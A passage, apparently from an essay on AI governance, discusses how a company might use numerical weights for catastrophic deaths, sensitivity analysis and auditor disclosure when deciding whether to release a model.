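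Numerical weights settle such cases, and sensitivity analysis makes the weights easier to defend. In the worked example with 1 million deaths, weights of 3 and 6 both lead to restricted release, so readers who disagree about the weight could agree on the decision, and the company would gain nothing by switching between the two. The company would also have to vary the probability of catastrophe, because a precise treatment of the weights can hide a guess about the risk. According to *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, the European Medicines Agency doesn't require this kind of modelling because of open questions about how best to use it and communicate the results. A legislature might therefore apply a requirement first to the few decisions with the highest stakes.

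Disclosure to an auditor protects sensitive details better than the other designs that reveal weights. Collman and colleagues would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who had the skill to recognise inadequate estimates and the power to halt dangerous work. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and who can only write a report, falls well short of that standard. Confidentiality also wouldn't fully prevent lawsuits, since a court might order the company to hand over the record.

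The public summary could still be informative without revealing the company's own weight. An auditor could report that the decision to release the model would change if each death in a catastrophe counted more than seven times as much as an ordinary death. The auditor could also confirm that the company fixed its weights before testing and used the same ones for its previous model. Someone who thinks the right weight is 20 would then know that they disagree with the release, but not how far the company's weight is from theirs.
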